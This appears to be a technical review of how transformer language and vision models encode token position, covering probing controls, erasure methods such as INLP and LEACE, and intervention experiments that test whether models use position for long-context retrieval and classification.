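Using a frozen probe is defensible, however, because the model's own later layers were also trained only on positions up to 8K and can't be refitted when a longer input arrives. If the position signal changes form, they may misread it just as the probe does. A frozen probe could then be a better guide to the model's difficulties than a refitted one. This assumes that the later layers use position and read it in roughly the way the probe does, and the study establishes neither.

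### Similar probes, different retrieval

The T5 model is the hardest case for positional overfitting to explain. Its frozen probes stay accurate up to about 16K and then worsen, much like those of the NoPE model, yet at 32K it scores 82.0% on retrieval while the NoPE model scores 22.0%. The only difference between the models is that T5 has distance biases. If an unreadable position signal were enough to ruin retrieval, the T5 model should also have scored poorly.

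The T5 model may well rely less on absolute position because it gets local order from its biases. But that explanation is about what the model uses, and the probes measured only what the hidden states contain. The probes' failure and the model's also don't clearly coincide. The NoPE model had already lost 22 points at 16K, where its probes still worked, and the collapse during training was measured at 128K, four times the longest input the probes were tested on.

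Longer inputs can also worsen both probe and task performance without one decline causing the other. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that padding a prompt with generic text changed a model's hidden states, made probes transfer less well, and lowered the model's task score. The two declines in the NoPE model could similarly be separate effects of length.

Attention spreading over too many tokens is a likely candidate for such an effect. The study measured this spread by entropy, which is higher when attention is less concentrated. It also recorded how often at least one layer of the model ranked a chunk containing the needed evidence first.

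| Encoding | Decodability at 30,000 steps | Average change in entropy, 8K to 64K | Evidence ranked first at 64K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NoPE | 47.48% | 1.453 | 43% |
| T5 biases | 36.72% | 0.807 | 77% |
| HoPE | 14.91% | 0.201 | 88% |
| RoPE | Not probed | 1.725 | 2% |

Even at 64K, the NoPE model ranked over 90% of the evidence among its top eight chunks somewhere in the network, but it often ranked something else above the right passage.

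Across the three probed models, decodability has a correlation of 0.98 with the change in entropy and −0.89 with evidence ranking. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above 0.997 in size when there are only three points. The RoPE model was not probed, but if its decodability were about 15%, like that of its close relative HoPE, including it would lower the correlation with entropy to about 0.24 and make the one with evidence ranking slightly positive. The paper acknowledges that its associations rest on three configurations.

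Repeating the training runs would also help. Hu and colleagues had earlier trained a HiLS model without positional encoding at the same size and with nominally the same recipe. It averaged 43% at 32K and 14% at 128K, while the later study's model averaged 22% and 1%. The long-range failure seems robust, since a seven-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues converted to this design also fell from a retrieval score of 99.67% at 8K to 0.33% at 64K. They did not probe that model for position, so its result does not help identify the cause.

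A model run without a positional encoding can still work on long inputs. Gelberg and colleagues trained models with RoPE, removed the encoding after pretraining, and found that the models worked on sequences far beyond their training length. This could fit the overfitting account, because a model trained with RoPE may be less likely to learn its own absolute position code. Comparing position probes on such a model with probes on one trained without an encoding from the start would be a good test.

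### Why a lower probe error is not a goal in itself

Overfitting may still be the correct explanation, but either way, a more accurate position probe does not mean a better model, as the ALiBi model of Haviv and colleagues already suggested. The HoPE model had the least decodable position of the three, yet it kept over 80% of its retrieval ability at 512K. The model with the lowest probe error scored zero at that length.

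Choosing the model with the highest probe error would also be unreliable. With ordinary attention instead of HiLS, position was again harder to decode with HoPE than with NoPE, but the HoPE model averaged only 28% on retrieval at 32K and 0% at 128K. Sharpening its attention on long inputs raised the 32K score to 72% without changing its weights or positional encoding.

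## What else a position probe may be reading

A probe can reach a low error without reading a position signal. The content of a text changes from beginning to end, so it can hint at a token's position, and other quantities, such as the number of sentences so far, rise with the token index. A powerful probe may also compute much of the position estimate itself.

### Clues in the text

A news story often opens with a place and a date, and a scientific paper ends with its references. If every sequence starts at the beginning of a document, a probe can use a hidden state that represents "list of references" to predict that the token comes late, even if the model doesn't count tokens.

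The simplest control is to train the same probe on the token embeddings alone, before any attention. Haviv and colleagues ran a similar test on the first layer of their NoPE model, where the probe did no better than random guessing, so single words gave it little help. The probe may still use clues that depend on context in later layers, which can combine many words into a feature such as "this is a conclusion" that no single embedding contains.

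*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes for word categories, uses a finer version of this control, shuffling labels only among tokens that match in frequency, length and similar features. A position study could shuffle the indices among all occurrences of the same word. A probe trained on those labels can use only the word, so any further drop in error with the real labels must come from context. The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 shuffles, as in that study, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 shuffles.

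Random cropping tests whether the probe is using clues from context. The researcher starts each sequence at a random point in its document and labels tokens by their index in the crop. The cropped sequences are similar to the model's usual input because, as *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) notes, developers usually join training documents and cut them into chunks that can begin anywhere.

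The starting points need to cover a wide range, however. Suppose a probe could tell exactly how far into the document a token lies, but not where the crop began. For crops of $L$ tokens that start anywhere in the first $K$ tokens of a document, with $K$ at least as large as $L$, its best possible score would be

$$
R^2 = \frac{L}{2K}.
$$

If 1,024-token crops start within the first 1,024 tokens, content alone could still give an $R^2$ as high as 0.5. Spreading the starting points over 10,240 tokens lowers this limit to 0.05 but requires documents of more than 11,000 tokens. Haviv and colleagues do not state where in a document their probing sequences begin, and their validation documents average only 1,300 tokens.

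With learned position vectors, a researcher can instead keep the text fixed and shift the numbering. Lequeu and colleagues did this while training their two-stream model, numbering each text from a random starting point so that content and position would not be correlated. Their table has only 512 positions, so a 512-token sequence cannot be shifted. A probing experiment could use 256-token texts and check whether the probe's predictions shift with the numbering.

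Shuffling the tokens of each document makes every word equally likely at every index, and using random tokens instead also removes the document's shared vocabulary. Chi and colleagues went further by using random vectors. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, ran random-token controls for relative position. They measured whether nearby tokens have similar hidden states, which could also happen because neighbouring words in real text tend to concern the same subject. They also compared each similarity with that of tokens 4,096 apart, which removes similarity common to the whole text but not similarity due to the local subject.

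A probe's success on shuffled text is good evidence of a position signal, but a failure is ambiguous because the model never saw such text in training. The same applies to a held-out vocabulary, the control that Zuo and colleagues used with digits, so cropping is a better first test.

Comparing models on the same text also helps estimate how much of a probe's result comes from content. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* reports position decodability of 47% for the NoPE model and 15% for the HoPE model. If the two models represent content about equally well, content can account for at most about 15 of the NoPE model's 47 points.

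### List order and other correlates

Random crops do not separate the token index from quantities the model could count within the crop, such as the segment number that Lequeu and colleagues probed for.

Templated prompts make this problem worse. *Shifting Mechanisms* examines how a model's positional encoding affects the way it retrieves facts from a prompt. It compares three models with 665 million parameters each. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second uses sliding-window attention over only 128 tokens in every other layer. The third also removes RoPE from the full-attention layers. Each prompt assigns 20 objects to lettered boxes, in the form "the hat is in Box A". A logistic regression on the hidden state at each box letter, at layer 15 of 30, predicts the item's place in the list. As a content control, a second probe predicts which of 82 objects is in the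 box, where chance is about 1.2%.

| Model | List place, 16K training | List place, 32K | Object, 16K | Object, 32K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE | 94.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| RoPE with sliding windows | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Sliding windows, no RoPE in full-attention layers | 82.7% | 83.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers makes list order harder to decode. The object, which serves as the control, stays easy to decode, so the third model's hidden states have not become harder to read in general. List order can still be decoded with 83% accuracy, far above the 5% expected by chance.

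The study interprets the target as an "ordering ID", a representation of "third" or "fourth" that the model could later use to look up an item. The probe could equally be reading the token index. If each object is one token and a comma separates the items, every item takes seven tokens. The first box letter is then the 6th token, the second is the 13th and the twentieth is the 139th, so a box's place in the list determines its letter's token index, and vice versa. The study randomized the objects, which prevents the probe from using their identity but doesn't separate list place from token index.

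The study proposes that the drop occurs because the layers with RoPE have only a local view, which makes a consistent order hard to learn. But given the token count of these prompts, the first 18 box letters can attend back to the start of the list within a single window. The short window can't be the direct obstacle here, so the explanation would have to be that the model failed to learn a reliable code from its longer training texts.

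Adding filler of varying length before the list would separate an item's list position from its token index. For example, a 70-token preamble puts the fifth item where the fifteenth used to be. A probe trained on the original prompts should still predict 5 if it reads list position, but 15 if it reads token index. Two new probes, one for each quantity, could be trained on prompts with preambles of 0 to 1,000 tokens. List position would then account for only 2% of the variance in token index.

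Even with the preamble, an item's place in the list still correlates with the number of tokens since the list began. Adding a separately drawn number of filler tokens, between 0 and 20, after each item would barely help. The differences average out, and list place still accounts for 96% of the variance in that distance. Keeping the spacing constant within each prompt and varying it between prompts works better. If the items start between 7 and 70 tokens apart, list place accounts for only about 54% of the variance.

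Another approach is to shuffle labels while holding the correlate fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with position as the correlate. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run leads to the right answer. Copying succeeds more often for early states, so a probe could score well by reading position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A position study could instead shuffle token indices among tokens with the same sentence number. If the error did not rise, the probe would be reading the sentence number.

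### Control tasks and selectivity

A position probe can't count tokens itself because its input is a single hidden state. But it can compute a vector's norm, recover m from 1/m, or memorize its training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Their main example is predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

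| Probe on ELMo, an early language model | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

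*Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes a property. For position, though, it is hard to find a control task that supports this reading:

- **Random labels for words.** This measures whether the probe can memorize the vocabulary, which helps with position only if words predict position. The token-embedding control tests that directly.
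- **Labels swapped between sequences.** *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves each sequence's whole series of labels to another sequence. In a position study this changes nothing, because token 5 has the label 5 in every sequence.
- **Labels shuffled within each sequence.** A regression probe should then do no better than the constant predictor. A lower error would reveal a leak between training and test data, but the control does not measure what the probe contributes.
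- **Positions renamed by a fixed permutation.** Suppose position 500 becomes 12 and position 501 becomes 907, in every text. A classifier is just as accurate as before, because each class keeps its weights under a new name. Its selectivity is therefore zero, even if it reads a perfect position signal.

A regression usually can't fit the renamed positions, because its output would have to jump between neighbouring positions. The renaming therefore tests only whether the hidden states change smoothly with position. As explained earlier, it can fail to test even that when the hidden states have more dimensions than there are positions.

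A more general objection, from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), is to Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The paper argues that good accuracy on a control task cannot be credited to the probe alone, since a probe can memorize labels for words only if the hidden states identify the words.

### Presence and ease of extraction

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between reading a property and learning the task, and they see no reason to penalize memorization. They say probing should estimate the mutual information between hidden states and labels, which is how much the hidden states reduce uncertainty about the labels. Apart from sampling error, any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

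Their argument implies that if no two sentences give the same hidden states, we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about the model. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and none is lost if every sentence gives different hidden states, so the hidden states contain exactly as much of this information as the sentence itself.

The argument applies even more strongly to position, because the input sequence determines every token's index exactly. In a causal model, a hidden state depends on the current token and all the tokens before it. If different prefixes always produce different hidden states, each hidden state determines its whole prefix, including the prefix's length. (Text that repeats one token is an exception in NoPE models, as Gelberg and colleagues showed.) A perfect probe with exact arithmetic would then have zero error even on the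 HoPE model, where the real probe had a decodability of 15%. Position probes therefore measure how easily a certain kind of probe can extract the position with limited data and precision, not whether the information is present.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that it is meaningful to ask how easily information can be extracted, but say that ease is hard to define. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure it by the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who, like the sender, already has the hidden states. This count includes the bits needed to communicate the probe.

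In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. With $B$ blocks, the first of which holds $m$ labels, the total length is

$$
m\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B}\ \sum_{y\,\in\,\text{block } j} \log_2\frac{1}{q_j(y)},
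$$

where $q_j(y)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$ gives to the correct label $y$. A signal that is easy to learn pays off early and gives a short code.

Suppose there are 100,000 hidden states and 1,024 possible positions. Without a probe, encoding each label takes 10 bits, or 1,000,000 in total. Suppose also that the final probes on two layers both narrow each position down to 32 equally likely values, so that each label takes 5 bits. If the first probe reaches this accuracy after 1,000 labels and the second learns nothing until it has seen 50,000, the codes take 505,000 and 750,000 bits, even though the final error is the same for both layers. Each block should consist of whole documents, or the probe could match neighbouring tokens across blocks.

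In Voita and Titov's experiments, code length was more reliable than accuracy. On ELMo's embedding layer, their neural probe was more accurate on the control task than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code was 1.6 times as long for the control labels. Code length also separated trained layers from random ones more clearly. On the first layer above the embeddings, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for one with random weights, while the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long. Code length would therefore be a good measure for comparing trained and untrained NoPE models.

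*How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a related measure called usable information, the number of bits by which a chosen family of probes reduces uncertainty about the label. With 1,024 equally common positions, this is 10 bits minus the classifier's average test loss in bits, so it needs no extra experiment. Unlike mutual information, it can increase from layer to layer, because a layer can put information into a form that is easier to read. Reporting it for both linear and MLP probes would show how many bits only the MLP probe can extract.

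### When a probe fails

If position is almost always present in principle, a failed probe can't show that it is absent. The failure may come from too little data, the wrong kind of probe or poor optimization. Chi and colleagues suggest that poor optimization explains the weak results in the lowest layers, where very small variances make the probe hard to train. Haviv and colleagues' result at the first NoPE layer may therefore be partly due to a problem in training the probe.

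When a linear probe fails to recover position, a natural first check is to try a nonlinear one. In *Refit the Probe*, small neural networks did no better than linear probes on the properties that the linear probes read poorly, so the linear form probably wasn't the cause. A second check is to run the same procedure on hidden states known to contain position, such as those of a model with learned position vectors. If the probe fails there too, its failure on other hidden states is weak evidence that they lack position.

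A model can also encode relative position even when a probe for absolute position fails. Puvvada and colleagues (2025) could decode absolute position from models with full NoPE attention in every layer, but not from hybrids that alternate full NoPE attention with sliding-window layers. Dawes and colleagues then showed that such hybrids encode relative position. A sliding-window layer roughly averages the last $w$ tokens, so the averages at two positions $d$ tokens apart share a fraction $1 - d/w$ of their tokens. With a window of 64, positions ten tokens apart have a similarity of 0.84 anywhere in the text. With full attention, the similarity at the same distance is 0.995 around the 1,000th token, which is much harder to distinguish from that of closer neighbours. The pattern was already present in untrained models and grew stronger with training.

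The third model in *Shifting Mechanisms* is also such a hybrid, yet a linear probe predicted an item's place in the list with about 83% accuracy. The two results are compatible if the model tracks list order without a general token count, or if it can locate tokens only in short prompts. Varying the preamble would help decide between these explanations.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to have found a position signal should report:

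- the error of the same probe on token embeddings alone
- the error on random crops, with starting points spread over a range much longer than the crops
- the error on shuffled text or on words absent from the probe's training data
- for templated prompts, results with varied preambles and spacing
- the same probe's error on an untrained copy of the model
- code length or usable information, for both linear and nonlinear probes
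- for any negative result, a test on hidden states known to contain position

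## Testing whether the model uses the position a probe reads

To test whether a model uses position, researchers can erase the position information in its hidden states or replace it with different values, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. Either change can also disturb other information, so the result means little without control experiments.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed the erasure test. They erased a linguistic property from BERT's final hidden states by deleting the directions from which linear probes could predict it. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any erasure.

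| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Most common answer | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after erasure | After deleting as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe found the starts of phrases far more often than a constant guess would, yet erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure lowered BERT's accuracy. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, since this experiment changed only the last one. BERT's accuracy fell slightly when Elazar and colleagues masked the words and erased phrase boundaries from the middle layers.

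### Linear erasure in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has the coordinates (p + c, c), where p is the token's position relative to the middle of the text and c is an unrelated property of its content. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe recovers position exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Two tokens with c = 1 at positions 1 and −1 have the hidden states (2, 1) and (0, 1). Successfully erasing position should make these states identical.

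| Erasure method | Token at p = 1 | Token at p = −1 | $R^2$ of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Delete the probe's direction | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Delete the direction in which averages differ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The obvious method is to delete the direction the probe reads, (1, −1). The old probe then gives the same answer for every token, but a new probe can still use the difference that remains. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore keeps training new probes and deleting the directions they read until no linear probe succeeds. Elazar and colleagues used this method, called INLP. In this example, a second round would delete the content along with the rest of the position signal.

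A better choice is the direction in which the average hidden state changes with position. The average at position p is (p, 0), so deleting the first coordinate removes position in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced this approach, called mean projection, and found that it disturbs the remaining information less than INLP.

*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that works. The method rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, deletes the directions correlated with the target, and undoes the rescaling. For a single number such as position, this amounts to

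$$
h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}\,(\hat p - \bar p),
$$

where $\hat p$ is the linear regression's prediction and $\bar p$ is the mean position. In the example, LEACE subtracts the predicted position from the first coordinate and leaves the content in both.

After this step, no linear regression can beat a constant prediction, but a linear classifier might. On the full-circle code described earlier, LEACE would delete the sine and leave the cosine, which narrows the position down to two candidates. *LEACE* proves that to stop every linear classifier from beating a constant prediction, the average hidden state has to be the same at every position. This is difficult because position has so many classes. With 1,024 positions and 768 dimensions, sampling errors alone would make the estimated averages differ in every direction, so making them all equal would delete the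 whole hidden state. Erasing only the few directions in which the averages differ most would avoid this. None of these methods would remove a signal in the variance, like the one Chi and colleagues found.

### Why random directions matter

Deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions would ruin its predictions whatever those dimensions contained. In the first table, the random control did nearly as much damage as erasing grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment. With INLP, accuracy fell to 8.7% after the targeted deletions and to 4.7% after the random ones. Mean projection and LEACE needed to delete only 41 directions, and left accuracies of 79.5% and 86.8%, while the random controls stayed near 94%. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but much less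 than the original drop to 7% suggested.

Deleting a random direction can be too lenient a control, because random directions usually carry less variance than the direction under study. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a direction linked to how a model's earlier answers influence its later ones had between 1.8 and 63 times the average variance. Deleting it at every token raised perplexity in some models, but the increase came from deleting it at the first token, the attention sink. Experiments that erase position should therefore report results with and without the first token.

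### Removing position from vision transformers

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) combines position probes with interventions more completely than the language-model studies do. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens, without a causal mask. The models in the study use a 14 × 14 grid of patches, so a linear probe for exact position has 196 classes and a chance accuracy of 0.5%. Separate probes predict the row or the column, each with a chance accuracy of 7.1%.

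Neighbouring image patches often look alike, and sky tends to be at the top, so a probe could guess a patch's position from its content. To prevent this, the researchers shuffled the patches' contents before the first layer but left the position information in place. They also measured spatial structure with a rank correlation, which is high when nearby patches have more similar hidden states than distant ones.

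Four of the models add a learned position vector to each patch at the input. For each of these models, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They applied it to the input of the third layer and selected features by where on the patch grid the features were active. In the main model, 20 of the 3,840 features qualified, and most of those 20 responded to a single row or column or to two adjacent ones.

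Zeroing these 20 features cut the probe's accuracy from 99.7% to 22.9%. Zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1%, but most random features are almost always inactive, so this control is weak. The researchers also zeroed random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the original 20, and the probe still scored nearly 100%.

However, the 20 features do not hold all the position information. When the researchers added back the part that the autoencoder's reconstruction had missed, the probe recovered to 67%. The table below gives results for the main model. The researchers kept the missed part for the first five rows. For the last two, they changed the position vectors directly, without an autoencoder.

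| Change | Exact-position probe | Image classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0% | 81.2% |
| Position features swapped with the same patch of another image | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Position features swapped between patches of one image | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| Position features set to zero | 67.2% | 61.5% |
| Matched random features set to zero | Not reported | 76.6% |
| Position vectors permuted at the input | 100.0% | 28.5% |
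| Position vectors removed | 0.6% | 24.9% |

The two swaps are the best evidence that the model uses these features as position. Both give each patch feature values from a real image, but only the swap within an image changes the position they indicate. In the three models that could be tested, that swap lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than the other. Some of the loss may occur because the swapped features contradict position information elsewhere in the hidden state, but this contradiction could lower accuracy only if the model used the features as position.

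A newly trained probe reveals little about whether the model uses position. Permuting the position vectors left each place on the grid with its own vector, so a new probe identified every place perfectly. But the model's later layers had learned the old arrangement, so classification accuracy fell almost as far as it did without any position vectors.

### Rotary models rebuild what was removed

The other models in the main comparison use RoPE, where a patch's row sets half of the rotations and its column sets the other half. Mannes and colleagues could therefore remove position by switching the rotations off instead of erasing it from hidden states. With all rotations off, the row and column probes fell to about 8%, close to chance. With only the row rotations off, the row probe fell to chance and the column probe lost at most seven points.

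The reference point for absolute position in these models is the edge of the image, where a patch has neighbours on only one side. At the fifth layer, the row and column probes were right 95–100% of the time at the edge but only 14–56% in the centre. Blocking attention to the special tokens, which have no position on the grid, left accuracy at the edge at 72–91%.

The researchers then switched the rotations off in only the first six of the 12 layers. By the last layer, the models had rebuilt 50–71% of their normal spatial structure. Exact position recovered less well. When only the row or only the column rotations were off in those six layers, the probe for that coordinate regained 21–47% of its normal advantage over chance. The models with learned vectors rebuilt almost nothing after losing their position features, because they receive position only at the input.

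Rebuilding can make position seem less important than it is. In the main RoPE model, classification fell from 84.6% to 70.5% with the rotations off in the first six layers, but to 38.8% with all of them off. Testing only the early layers would have shown a drop of 14 points instead of 46. Backup mechanisms can also hide the role of a single head. Switching off the rotations of one head in the last six layers reduced performance by 0.5 points in the intact model, but by 4.3 points when the rotations in the first six layers were also off.

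A probe's accuracy can also rise while the model gets worse at its task. In a model trained with both encodings, switching off the rotations raised the exact-position probe's accuracy at the fifth layer from 85.1% to 88.6%, while classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. The hidden states still contained position from the learned vectors, but the model also needed the rotations to direct its attention.

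Part of such a loss could come from unfamiliar input, since the models had never run without rotations. As a control, Mannes and colleagues gave each patch the rotation of another randomly chosen patch. Classification accuracy in the main RoPE model fell to about 34%, slightly lower than without rotations. They conclude that the loss comes from missing position rather than from unfamiliar rotations. The control supports this but doesn't settle it, because wrong positions can cause errors of their own as well as remove the correct information.

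### Erasing position from language models

A causal language model applies its mask in every layer, so later layers may rebuild a position signal after it is erased. This could happen even in a model like GPT-2, which adds its position vectors only once. Models without a causal mask can also rebuild erased information. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A small effect from erasing position in a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use position. The same caution applies to the 3% effect that Ruscio and colleagues got by removing one position direction.

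*LEACE* offers a remedy called concept scrubbing, which erases a property from the first layer's input, runs that layer, fits a new eraser to the output, and repeats this through the network. Scrubbing parts of speech from a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas erasing random directions had no effect. Scrubbing would not fully remove position, because the causal mask would still affect the attention weights within each layer. Removing the mask would reveal the words to be predicted.

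Dong and colleagues come closest to an erasure test for token index. In the attention layers, they replaced each token's position average with the overall average, for tokens from about the fifth to the 256th. Perplexity rose by 35% in their NoPE model (7.56 to 10.23) but by less than 1% in their RoPE model (6.06 to 6.11). This suggests that the NoPE model depends much more on the position information in those hidden states. A random change of the same size would be a useful control. Making the same replacement for the first four tokens raised perplexity above 1,000 in both models, probably more because it damaged the attention sink than because it removed position information.

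Averaging can also create hidden states that never occur normally. If hidden states encode position on a circle, the overall average is at the centre, where no token's state lies. A model might fail because it can't process such a state, even if it makes little use of position.

### Moving a position code

Replacing one position with another avoids this problem. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared removing a property with changing it to its other value. The property was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Changing it was more reliable than removing it in every layer of BERT. They judged reliability by whether separate probes detected the intended change and no change in another property.

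Replacement worked well in experiments on list order. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a LLaMA model two sentences, each placing a person in the capital of a country, and asked where each person lived. Exchanging the rotary positions of the two names, or of the two countries, hardly changed the answers. Feng and Steinhardt then computed the average difference between hidden states at the first and second places, added it to the first country's hidden states and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy on the two questions fell from 99% and 100% to 0% and 3%, because the model now matched each person with the other country. Also exchanging the names in this way restored accuracy to 97% and 99%, so the drop was not simply due to damaged hidden states. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

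The model therefore uses some code in its hidden states that distinguishes the first pair from the second. This code isn't necessarily a token index, but the average difference could include one because the second country always comes later in the text.

Longer lists make the position code less reliable. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of 20 groups and copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another that asked about a different place in the list. They designed the prompts so that using the place and using the words would give different answers. In a small Gemma model, the copied place determined the answer near the ends of the list but only about 20% of the time in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from nearby places, as expected from an imprecise position code.

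Yu and colleagues tested a signal closer to token index in a Mistral model that had to find one of 50 key-value pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the tokens of the sought pair from attending to anything before the pair, which should make their hidden states resemble those of the first pair. Later layers then attended to the sought pair more strongly, and retrieval improved wherever the pair was placed. This may be partly because the intervention also kept the content of earlier pairs out of those hidden states. But subtracting a constant from coordinate 213, which varies steadily with position, also greatly increased attention to a pair. This is good evidence that the coordinate affects attention, though it may encode information besides position.

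The paired swaps of Mannes and colleagues would suit this problem. A researcher could swap a coordinate's values between tokens at the same position in two texts, then between tokens at different positions in one text. If only the second swap changed the model's attention, the effect would come from position rather than from other information in the coordinate.
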